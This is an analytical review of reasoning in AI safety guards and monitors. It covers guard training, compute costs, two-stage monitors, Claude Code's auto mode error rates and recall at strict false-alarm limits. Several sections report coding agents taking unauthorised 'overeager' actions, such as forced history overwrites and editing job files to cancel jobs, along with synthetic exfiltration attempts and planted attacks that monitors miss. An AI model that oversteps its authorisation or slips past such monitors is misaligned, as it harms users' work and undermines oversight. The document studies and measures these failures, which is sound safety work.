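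This supports Na's claim that an encoder can compete with a far larger guard model. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because Jeon and colleagues compared different kinds of model and didn't test the same judge with and without reasoning. The best judges may have done better because of their size, general knowledge or better instructions.

### A different way to train on reasoning

A same-base comparison can also mislead if the training method suits one side better. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, found that the usual method can badly handicap a guard that reasons. Their guard, ARBITER, is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with low-rank adapters. It writes the strongest case that a prompt is harmless, then the strongest case that it is harmful, then a short comparison. It then names the winning side and gives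 its verdict and any words it finds that make the prompt unsafe. The base model wrote its own training traces from the prompts, without seeing the correct labels.

Ordinary training averages the error over every token in the output. ARBITER's reasoning takes up to 88 tokens. If the label were a single token and nothing else followed, the label would account for about 1% of the average, and the model could reduce its error mostly by imitating the prose. Islam and colleagues instead average the error within each part of the output, then add up the parts:

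L = 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.5 L_winner + L_label + L_explanation + 0.1 L_format + 0.2 L_alignment

The explanation term covers the quoted words, and the format term covers fixed punctuation and field names. The alignment term mainly pushes the comparison towards the correct side. Counting only the reasoning and the label, these weights raise the label's share from 1% to 91%. The exact weights matter little, since the guard scored 87.9 on a development set with these weights and 88.1 with all of them set to one.

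The researchers trained guards on three datasets and tested each guard on all three. The F1 scores below are for harmful prompts. "Simple reasoning" means thinking the decision through without arguing both sides.

| Trained on | Tested on | No reasoning, ordinary loss | Simple reasoning, ordinary loss | Simple reasoning, new loss | ARBITER (both sides, new loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
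| Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.5 | 58.7 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 71.9 | 67.4 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
| ToxicChat | Aegis 2.0 | 73.7 | 47.0 | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 81.3 | 52.6 | 83.3 | 82.2 |

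With the ordinary loss, simple reasoning did worse than no reasoning in all nine cases, sometimes by more than 20 points. With the new loss, simple reasoning did better than no reasoning in seven cases, and ARBITER did better in eight. Neither did better than no reasoning when the guard trained on WildGuardMix was tested on ToxicChat.

The benefit is less consistent on unfamiliar data. In the six cases where the training and test sets differ, the guard without reasoning averages 75.3. Simple reasoning averages 67.3 with the ordinary loss and 75.1 with the new one, so the new loss only brings it back to about the level of the guard without reasoning. ARBITER averages 76.8, which is 1.5 points higher than that guard. Most of this lead comes from training on ToxicChat and testing on Aegis, where ARBITER scored 80.1 in this table but averaged 78.9 over three runs.

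The experiment also didn't test a guard trained with the new loss but without reasoning. The no-reasoning guard it did test writes quoted words and formatting as well as a label, so the ordinary loss could give its label too little weight too. The new loss might have improved that guard as much as the others, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning alone explains ARBITER's lead over it.

The result still matters for Na's comparison, which used the ordinary loss and so could have understated what reasoning can do. Two findings suggest that the handicap was smaller there. Na's reasoning Llama scored about as well as the label-only version, with none of the collapses in the table. Sreedhar and colleagues also cut their traces from 300 tokens to 15, which should have made the labels count for more, but the average score didn't change. Losing some of the reasoning may have offset that advantage.

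### Reasoning in training but not in use

DT-Guard, a four-billion-parameter guard from Ant Group, trains on reasoning but outputs only labels. Some, but not all, of its training examples include a chain of thought, and it wrote none in any of the tests. *DT-Guard* reports these F1 scores, averaged over prompts and responses.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.6 |
| Traces on every example | 82.8 |
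| Traces on half the examples | 84.0 |
| Traces on all borderline examples and half the rest | 86.0 |
| The same, plus extra training on examples it always got wrong | 86.4 |
| The same, plus preference training on examples it sometimes got wrong | 87.8 |

Including reasoning traces in every training example hurt the guard's performance, probably because it learned to rely on text that it later wasn't allowed to write. Dropping the traces from half the examples recovered part of the loss. Restoring them for every borderline example recovered the rest, but the result was only 0.4 points better than training on labels alone. The later stages added another 1.8 points, but they also used traces, and the developers didn't try them without traces. They also didn't test the finished guard with its reasoning switched on, so the effect of switching it off is unknown.

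DT-Guard also writes a little before its safety verdict. It labels the user's intent as normal, risky or an attack, then names a harm category. Each label can influence what follows, so they amount to a very short chain of thought. Adding the intent label raised the average from 85.1 to 85.6, slightly more than the best mix of traces did.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained a Llama guard to judge both with and without written reasoning, and it beat their label-only guard even when it wrote no reasoning. This is better evidence that a model can absorb reasoning during training.

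Another guard, CoLaGuard, learns to replace the written steps with internal states, as the guard in *RealGuard* does. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the eight-billion-parameter CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner's macro-F1 while generating far fewer tokens.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a successor of this kind built by ARBITER's developers. LR-Guard appends 32 special tokens to the prompt: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. Training makes the model's internal states at these tokens resemble ARBITER's states as ARBITER writes the corresponding text. In use, the model processes all 32 tokens in one pass. LR-Guard beat ARBITER in six of nine tests, though its average lead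 was only about 0.2 points.

To check that the special tokens matter, the researchers replaced the tokens' internal states with those from a prompt that had the opposite label. The guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. The tokens evidently carry information that affects the verdict, but an ordinary classifier's internal states would carry such information too. A better test of the reasoning would be to train a guard with the same 32 tokens on the same labels, but with no ARBITER to imitate.

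### Why the NVIDIA and LeanGuard results differ

The results of the two same-base comparisons are closer than their conclusions suggest. In the NVIDIA study, reasoning raised the Llama guard's score by 0.9 points and the Gemma guard's by 2.3. In Na's study, which used a smaller Llama, reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 points. With so few runs, Na's result barely rules out a 0.9-point gain, if at all.

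Part of the gap may come from how the studies average their scores. NVIDIA's entire average gain came from two of its nine tests, OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. NVIDIA weighted all nine equally, so these two make up 22% of its average. Na also used both but gave larger test sets more weight, so they make up only about 10% of Na's average. The gains NVIDIA measured on these two tests add 1.4 points to its own average and would add about 0.7 to Na's. Na doesn't give separate benchmark scores for the two versions of Llama, so readers can't check whether reasoning helped on the same tests.

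The training differed too. The NVIDIA researchers used filtered traces from DeepSeek-R1 and trained for five epochs, while Na used GPT-4o's traces, one epoch and low-rank adapters. Better traces and longer training could both favour reasoning, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. Model size is a less convincing explanation, because the smaller model gained more in NVIDIA's study and *RealGuard* found no steady trend between one and eight billion parameters.

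The studies differ most in what they asked the guards to do. Sreedhar and colleagues also tested their guards on policies that weren't in the training data, where reasoning raised the average F1 from 84.5 to 87.8. Na didn't run this kind of test and couldn't have run it on LeanGuard as built, because the model's three heads answer fixed questions and its input doesn't include a policy. Na also expects reasoning to help with multi-step work, and applying unfamiliar rules is closer to that kind of work.

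## The case for reasoning only about flagged items

Two-stage monitors save time and computing power by reasoning only about what a fast check flags. The savings depend on how much of each the reasoning uses, which is easy to overstate.

### What a chain of thought costs

Na compares a reasoning guard with LeanGuard, the small encoder, by means of a formula. If the chain of thought is *T* tokens long, then

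cost of reasoner / cost of encoder ≥ (T + 1) × (size of reasoner / size of encoder)

where size means the number of parameters. For a chain of 100 tokens, a reasoner with 1.24 billion parameters and an encoder with 395 million, this comes to 101 × 3.14, or about 317. Na puts the gap more modestly, at roughly 100 times.

The formula counts a new pass over the whole input for each token the reasoner generates. Servers normally avoid these repeated passes with key-value caching. When a transformer processes a token, each layer computes numbers (keys and values) that are used again in processing later tokens. The server stores these numbers, so for each new token it only has to do that token's computation.

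The table shows the compute needed for both versions, given a 500-token input and a 100-token reasoning chain. The figures are based on about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and leave out some smaller computations that grow with the length of the text.

| Guard | Tokens processed | Operations | Relative to LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 500 | 0.4 trillion | 1 |
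| Llama guard, label only | 500 | 1.2 trillion | 3.1 |
| Llama guard with reasoning, caching | 600 | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 |
| Llama guard with reasoning, no caching | 50,500 | 125 trillion | 317 |

With caching, the reasoning guard needs 3.8 times as much arithmetic as LeanGuard, mostly because it is a bigger model. The reasoning chain adds only a fifth to the arithmetic the same Llama guard would need to give a label without reasoning.

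Cost also depends on memory access, however. While reading the input, a chip can process all 500 tokens together, but it must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token it generates. A busy server can share each fetch among many requests, so the real cost ratio depends on the load and probably lies somewhere between 3.8 and Na's figure.

Caching also leaves most of the delay in place. Each token depends on the one before it, so a 100-token chain takes about 100 sequential steps, while LeanGuard needs a single pass. The objection to reasoning is much stronger for the guards Na has in mind, which run on robots and must answer within one control cycle.

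### Monitors with a deadline

For most products, latency matters only when choosing between guards that are already accurate enough, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. But the most accurate guard can be too slow for a product that must respond in real time.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) measured how badly reasoning can miss a monitor's deadline. The researchers studied a driving model that states a manoeuvre in words and then plots a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It makes a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 milliseconds for each. The monitor's judge, usually a language model, decides whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. The researchers tested several judges on 100 plans, including 26 that human annotators had marked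 as mismatches.

| Judge | Tokens generated | Median time | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | none | 0.002 s | 0.38 |
| Jev 1.14 | none | 0.10 s | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 691 | 3.75 s | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,757 | 30.5 s | 0.71 |

Jev, which returns a probability for each possible answer and generates no text, was the only language-model judge that came close to the deadline. By the time DeepSeek finished checking one plan, the car would have made about 37 more, and one in twenty of its verdicts took over 12 seconds. Both judges ran on remote servers, so their times include network delays.

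Qwen ran locally and took roughly 6.4 milliseconds per token, so even a 100-token chain would take about 0.64 seconds. A single sentence of 15 tokens, which was enough for the NVIDIA guard on standard benchmarks, would take about a tenth of a second. Shortening the chain is therefore another way to limit the delay from reasoning, and it doesn't require a second stage.

Jev caught 23 of the 26 mismatches but also flagged 22 of the 74 sound plans. DeepSeek caught 21 mismatches and flagged only 7 sound plans. Because these are different models, we can't tell from this comparison what reasoning contributed. But their results would suit a two-stage monitor, in which a fast check like Jev misses little and a slower one like DeepSeek raises fewer false alarms.

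### How two stages combine

Suppose the fast check costs c₁ per item, the reasoning check costs c₂, and the fast check flags a share *p* of all items. The expected cost per item is

c₁ + p·c₂

This is less than reasoning about everything would take, as long as *p* is below 1 − c₁/c₂. Yu and colleagues didn't try this combination, but if Jev screened the driving plans and DeepSeek checked those it flagged, *p* would be 45%. The average time would be 0.10 + 0.45 × 3.75, or about 1.8 seconds, which is about half of what DeepSeek takes alone. A lower average helps little under a deadline, however, because each flagged plan would still take almost four seconds.

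Savings are much larger when the fast check flags few items. If violations are rare, nearly everything it flags is a false alarm, so the fraction of items flagged, *p*, is close to the check's false positive rate.

A two-stage monitor blocks an item only if both checks flag it. Its error rates are therefore products:

recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The fast check flags a share r₁ of violations and a share f₁ of harmless items. r₂ and f₂ are the same shares for the reasoning check, measured only on the items the fast check flagged, so the formulas don't assume that the two checks make independent errors. Those items may be harder or easier than ordinary traffic, so an operator can't take r₂ and f₂ from a test of the reasoning check alone.

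Since r₂ can't exceed one, the second stage can lower recall but never raise it. In the earlier example with Priya's branch, if the fast check let the command through, the reasoning that might have caught the mistake would never run. Operators therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the fast check and rely on the second stage to clear the false alarms.

### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

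Auto mode, the monitor for Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. Fixed rules first allow edits to files inside the user's project and actions such as reading files. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the fast check, which outputs a single token for yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before giving a verdict. By mid-November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

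Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor. The first was ordinary traffic from Anthropic employees. The second was real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders (exfiltration). The last column follows from the product formulas.

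| Test set | Measure | Fast check alone | Both stages | Effect of stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic (10,000) | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% | Clears 95% of false alarms |
| Overeager actions (52) | Share missed | 6.6% | 17% | Keeps 89% of detections |
| Synthetic exfiltration (1,000) | Share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | Keeps 96% of detections |

On ordinary traffic, the fast check flagged about 850 of 10,000 actions, and the reasoning check cleared about 810 of those. The reasoning check also cleared some actions that the fast check had correctly flagged. Recall for overeager actions fell from 93.4% to 83%, so r₂, the share of correctly flagged actions that the reasoning check also flagged, is 83/93.4, or 89%. For exfiltration, recall fell from 98.2% to 94.3%, so r₂ is 94.3/98.2, or 96%.

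In a million commands, 100 of them violations, the fast check alone would raise about 85,000 false alarms and catch 93 violations, if the rates for ordinary traffic and overeager actions carried over. Adding the second stage would cut the false alarms to about 4,000 but miss 10 more violations, leaving 83 caught.

The trade matters because repeated false alarms interrupt the user. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the denial to the agent, which usually finds another approach, so a single false alarm does little harm. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in. A session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 harmless actions on average with the fast check alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

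Reasoning only about flagged items also saves considerable compute. With *p* at about 8.5%, suppose a reasoning check used 20 times as much compute as a fast one (an invented ratio). The average item would then use 1 + 0.085 × 20, or 2.7 times as much compute as a fast check, compared with 20 times for reasoning about everything. Anthropic reduces the compute for the second stage further by giving both stages the same prompt except for the final instruction. The server can then reuse nearly all the keys and values it stored during the first check, so the remaining computation is mainly for the new chain of thought.

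The figures for overeager actions are uncertain because there were only 52 of them. A 17% miss rate means nine missed actions, with a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The fast check's 6.6% miss rate would be 3.4 actions, so it is probably an average over several runs. Anthropic also tuned the fast check on this same set, so its true miss rate may be higher. The exfiltration result is much more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, although the attempts were synthetic.

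These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Anthropic told only the fast check to err on the side of blocking. It asked the second stage to reason carefully instead. A less cautious instruction would probably clear some false alarms and miss some violations even if the monitor still answered in one token. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run the second stage with its usual degree of caution but without letting it reason.

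Anthropic's account of the misses suggests a weakness that more reasoning may not fix. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this with different prompts, but each one made the monitor worse overall.

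### Auto mode and human approvers

Few users seem to read every command carefully enough to make a 17% miss rate look poor by comparison. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Testers also became less careful during a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

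The testers weren't protecting their own work, so developers with something to lose might do better, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it. The study is good evidence that a monitor can do better than people who click "approve" out of habit, but weak evidence that the reasoning stage helps. Auto mode blocks an action only if the fast check has flagged it, so the fast check alone would have caught at least as many of these commands.

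Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users mostly chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Later improvements to auto mode came mainly from giving the monitor more information. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mostly by showing the monitor more about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those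 the earlier version had caught.

### Ambiguous requests and unchecked actions

Auto mode did far worse in a test built around vague instructions. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how precisely each request named its target, how many things it might affect and how risky the setting was. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%.

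Of those 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier. They were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode lets through unchecked because users can review and undo them. For example, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. Such edits are unusually effective in the benchmark because its simulated services keep their records in the project folder, whereas on a real cluster, editing a local file would probably not cancel anyone's job.

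The other 64 misses came from the classifier, which allowed 70.3% of the 91 unauthorised actions it checked. The exemption for file edits acts like another stage before the fast check. About 64% of the unauthorised actions reached the classifier, which blocked 30% of those, so overall recall was 19%.

The classifier did no better on branch deletions than on the rest, although Anthropic describes deleting a branch as a clear case for blocking. It checked every branch deletion and allowed 17 of the 22 unauthorised ones.

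Auto mode also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions that the classifier checked. Part of that may be due to a difference in policy, since the benchmark counts an action as authorised if it fits the scope of the request, while auto mode requires more explicit permission for destructive commands. But a stricter policy should have produced fewer misses, so it can't explain the 70.3% miss rate.

Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%. A Claude model also judged which actions were authorised, though a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The test is best read as a measure of performance on hard cases. It also shows that the miss rate depends heavily on the mix of requests, so an operator whose users give vague instructions should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's.

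*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same pipeline with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and an agent from another developer. On 682 coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 19.7% for the agent with no approval step, which ran outside Claude Code. The classifier may therefore not explain the whole difference.

The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own approver, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reads a short report of what changed, and undoes any command it blocks. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same model as judge, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, where the damage was hidden in scripts or programs that an innocent-looking command would run, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A judge that sees only the text of such a command can't reliably predict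 what the script will do, however long it reasons.

In the researchers' own agent loop, the approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the report. Running the command in isolation added about half a second if the approver allowed it and 1.5 seconds if not. The whole setup cost about two cents per task, which is affordable for a coding agent. But the approver examines every shell command, so a fast first check could reduce the delay.

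The driving study supports the same conclusion. All four judges became more accurate when they received each path's position relative to its lane as well as its raw coordinates. The small Qwen model with lane data scored an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 without it. The researchers also adapted the instructions to the new data, so the lane data may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, an operator with a limited budget may gain more by giving the monitor the right evidence than by having it reason longer without it.

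### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner and delayed checks

For biology and self-harm, OpenAI says it first uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out content on the subject. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard, then reviews that content against a detailed policy. The first stage is easier than auto mode's fast check because it only has to recognise that a conversation concerns biology, for example, and the reasoning model decides whether it breaks a rule. The drawback is a larger *p* wherever a subject is popular and mostly harmless.

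OpenAI uses more reasoning in other products. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute, or about 19 units for every 100 used on everything else. Because this is a maximum and OpenAI gives no breakdown by product, it can't be used to estimate how much compute a two-stage monitor needs. It does show that a large developer will sometimes devote a lot of compute to safety reasoning.

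OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously. The user gets the answer without waiting for the verdict, and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe. This removes the delay but saves no computation, so it complements a fast first stage rather than replacing it.

How well a delayed check works depends on how quickly the harm happens. If a chatbot begins a long set of dangerous instructions, a verdict after three seconds can still cut most of it off, and the operator can act against an account that keeps trying. But a command that deletes shared branches may finish before the monitor has written its first sentence, and the monitor can then only report the loss. Auto mode therefore checks an action before it runs. Checks on a user's prompt are easier to fit in because, as Artificial Analysis notes, they can often run while the main model prepares its answer.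 A check on the answer may force the operator to hold the text back until the verdict arrives.

### Guards with a reasoning switch

One model can handle both stages of a two-stage monitor. NVIDIA describes its Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B as a guard with two modes, one that labels quickly and one that reasons first. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 offers a similar choice. gpt-oss-safeguard offers low, medium and high reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

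A single switchable guard uses less memory than two separate models. It can also reuse its saved computation on the input if the instruction to reason comes at the end of the prompt, as in auto mode. But a blind spot in the model is likely to affect both stages.

The switch also lets an operator decide when to use reasoning by the type of rule instead of by how suspicious an item looks. NVIDIA recommends the fast mode for its standard harm categories. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, the option to write a short trace before the verdict is part of the mode for custom policies, where NVIDIA's earlier experiments had also found that reasoning helped. *p* is then the share of traffic that falls under custom rules, and reasoning can still catch violations there that a fast check would have missed. An operator could also run both modes on every item and average their scores, but every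 item would then require reasoning.

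## How reasoning affects detection when false alarms must be rare

Most traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than human reviewers can handle. Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which 1,000 are violations. The table uses error rates that Chegini and colleagues at Apple measured on benchmarks for an eight-billion-parameter Llama monitor with reasoning on and off.

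| Reasoning | Limit on false positives | Recall | Violations caught | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | None (15.3% at the default threshold) | 76.9% | 769 | 152,847 | 199 |
| On | 1% | 13.8% | 138 | 9,990 | 72 |
| Off | 1% | 40.0% | 400 | 9,990 | 25 |
| On | 0.1% | 3.7% | 37 | 999 | 27 |
| Off | 0.1% | 19.8% | 198 | 999 | 5 |

At the default threshold, reviewing every false alarm for one minute would take one person more than a year of full-time work. A 1% limit on false alarms cuts that to about a month. The limit also lowers recall, and under it the monitor catches almost three times as many violations without reasoning as with it.

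Even 1% is lenient for traffic like this. If π is the share of messages that are violations, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the recall, the number of false alarms per catch is

(1 − π)·f / (π·r)

With π at 0.1% and recall at 40%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04% before catches equalled false alarms.

### Recall with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues trained the Llama monitor on GuardReasoner's data, including the reasoning traces, then ran it with and without written reasoning. They also tested eight models with no extra training. They prompted five ordinary chat models to give either a label alone or reasoning followed by a label. The other three (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) reason by default, and the researchers suppressed the reasoning by starting the output with an empty reasoning block. In every case, the score was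 the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" at the verdict token.

The safety tests used nine of GuardReasoner's benchmark sets, four of prompts and five of responses. These are the averages, weighted by the size of each set:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Recall at 1% without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained as a monitor | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
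| Llama 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

Reasoning lowered recall at 1% false positives for all nine models. In a second test, with a prompt that also asked for a confidence number, QwQ's recall was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. However, reasoning raised recall on some individual test sets. For example, K2-Think caught 40.9% of the violations in the Aegis set with reasoning and 28.4% without.

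Reasoning raised accuracy for seven of the nine, though usually by very little. Some of that gain probably reflects the default threshold of 0.5 rather than better judgement. On the OpenAI Moderation set, the trained Llama was 81.4% accurate with reasoning and 66.6% without. Yet its AUC, which measures how well it ranks harmful items above harmless ones, was 0.921 with reasoning and 0.950 without. Without reasoning, the monitor ranked items better but scored too many harmless ones above 0.5. An operator who chooses the threshold could correct that by raising it.

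On safety, there is little sign that reasoning offers a benefit to offset the lost recall. All nine models still did worse with reasoning at a 5% false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues also report results at a 15% rate for the five chat models, where reasoning made no difference for one model and made the other four worse.

The trade-off is clearer in the other task, hallucination detection, where a model checks whether the supplied documents support an answer. The tests covered the same eight untrained models and two versions of Lynx, a model trained for this task. Reasoning raised the smaller Lynx's accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0%. It lowered recall at 1% false positives for all ten models, but raised recall at 5% for five of them.

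An overall measure can hide this kind of reversal. On hallucinations, QwQ had a higher AUC with reasoning (0.921 against 0.889) but lower recall at 1% (39.2% against 51.8%). Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that explains how this can happen. They consider an operator who reviews the most suspicious share of items, and they average recall over every possible share from none to all:

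average recall = π/2 + (1 − π)·AUC

Here π is the share of items that the operator wants to find. Performance when the operator reviews 80% of items therefore counts as much as performance when the operator reviews 5%, although no operator with a million messages will review 800,000 of them.

Na found a gap similar to the one at Apple. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of violations and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two guards have different architectures, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The label-only Llama from Na's same-base comparison would have been a better baseline, but Na doesn't report its recall at this false positive rate.

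Wrong benchmark labels make all these recall figures less reliable. Suppose 3% of the items labelled harmless are really violations. A perfect monitor would score them like any other violation, so a threshold that flagged only 1% of the "harmless" items would catch about a third of the real violations. Mislabelled items lower recall both with and without reasoning, and they could lower it more for whichever mode judges better. But the trained Llama was only 3.6 points more accurate with reasoning, so wrong labels seem unlikely to explain a threefold gap in recall.

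### How wrong verdicts come to look certain

Chegini and colleagues traced the problem by stopping the chain of thought after each token and measuring the verdict probability. In one case, as the untrained eight-billion-parameter Llama classified a harmless message from ToxicChat, its probability that the message was unsafe rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% at the end.

The same upward trend appeared in the average over many false positives. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only items that ended with the verdict "unsafe", and those would tend to show a rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random. The distribution of scores is more convincing. With reasoning, most of the trained Llama's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. Without it, far more fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors were less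 confident.

Reasoning can reduce recall by giving harmless items the same score as violations. If 2% of harmless items and most violations all score 1.00 after rounding, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so a monitor limited to 1% false positives can't flag any. Extreme scores alone don't reduce recall, because recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. If reasoning turned every 0.7 into 0.99 and every 0.8 into 0.999, the operator could raise the threshold and keep the same recall.

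On HarmBench, a set of responses to harmful requests, the trained Llama with reasoning caught 89.0% of violations at its default threshold but also flagged 44.1% of harmless items. When false positives were limited to 1%, it caught no violations with reasoning and 21.2% without. On XSTest, QwQ's recall rose from 25.6% to 92.3% when the false positive limit was raised from 1% to 3%. Because XSTest is small, a few confident mistakes probably caused most of the loss in recall at the 1% limit.

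Na likewise attributes the 10.1% recall of the reasoning guard compared with LeanGuard to that reasoning guard's scores, which bunch near 0 and 1 and so differ too little to rank items finely.

Training on reasoning traces may make this worse. After training, Llama 8B's recall at a 1% false alarm rate fell from 29.5% to 13.8% when it reasoned, but rose from 31.8% to 40.0% when it didn't. GPT-4o wrote the training traces to fit known labels, so the label always agreed with the reasoning before it. A model trained this way can learn to be nearly certain of whatever label its own reasoning supports. Its verdict probability would then mostly measure whether the label fits the reasoning, rather than whether the reasoning is right.

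Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found direct evidence for this mechanism in models that answer questions about images. They took chains of thought that mentioned the model's final answer, masked every mention, and measured the answer's probability again. They then scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning a perfect ranking. Masking the mentions left the answers unchanged but raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

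A monitor's reasoning would be harder to mask, because every sentence can support "unsafe" without using the word. Still, the experiment suggests that much of the loss comes from reading the probability after the model has settled on an answer.

Monitors that don't reason can be overconfident too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares the guard it introduces, LLaDA-Guard, with Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards that label directly. It reports that Qwen3Guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence much more often than LLaDA-Guard was. Removing the chain of thought therefore doesn't guarantee a usable score, and an operator has to measure recall at the intended false-alarm limit either way.

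### An exception and three remedies

Reasoning can improve detection at a strict false positive limit if the monitor makes few false alarms to begin with. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 in the hallucination tests, QwQ caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at 1% false positives with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false positive rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so few false positives had to be removed to reach 1%. K2-Think and DeepSeek-R1 also did far better with reasoning on this set. On the safety sets, by contrast, QwQ's default false positive rate with reasoning was at least 5.2%.

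The title of Chegini and colleagues' paper said that reasoning "can hurt" recall in an earlier version, but "hurts" recall in the version published at a conference in March 2026. The CovidQA results support the earlier wording. Claude Code's auto mode also supports it, in a different way, because its reasoning stage reduced false positives to 0.4% with a yes-or-no verdict and no threshold to tune.

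The most successful remedy the Apple team tried was to run the model in both modes and average the two scores. On CovidQA, the average reached 79.2% recall at the 1% limit, better than either mode alone. It works partly by breaking ties. If reasoning gives a group of items the same score of 0.99, the average is

0.495 + s/2

where *s* is the score without reasoning, so *s* alone determines their order.

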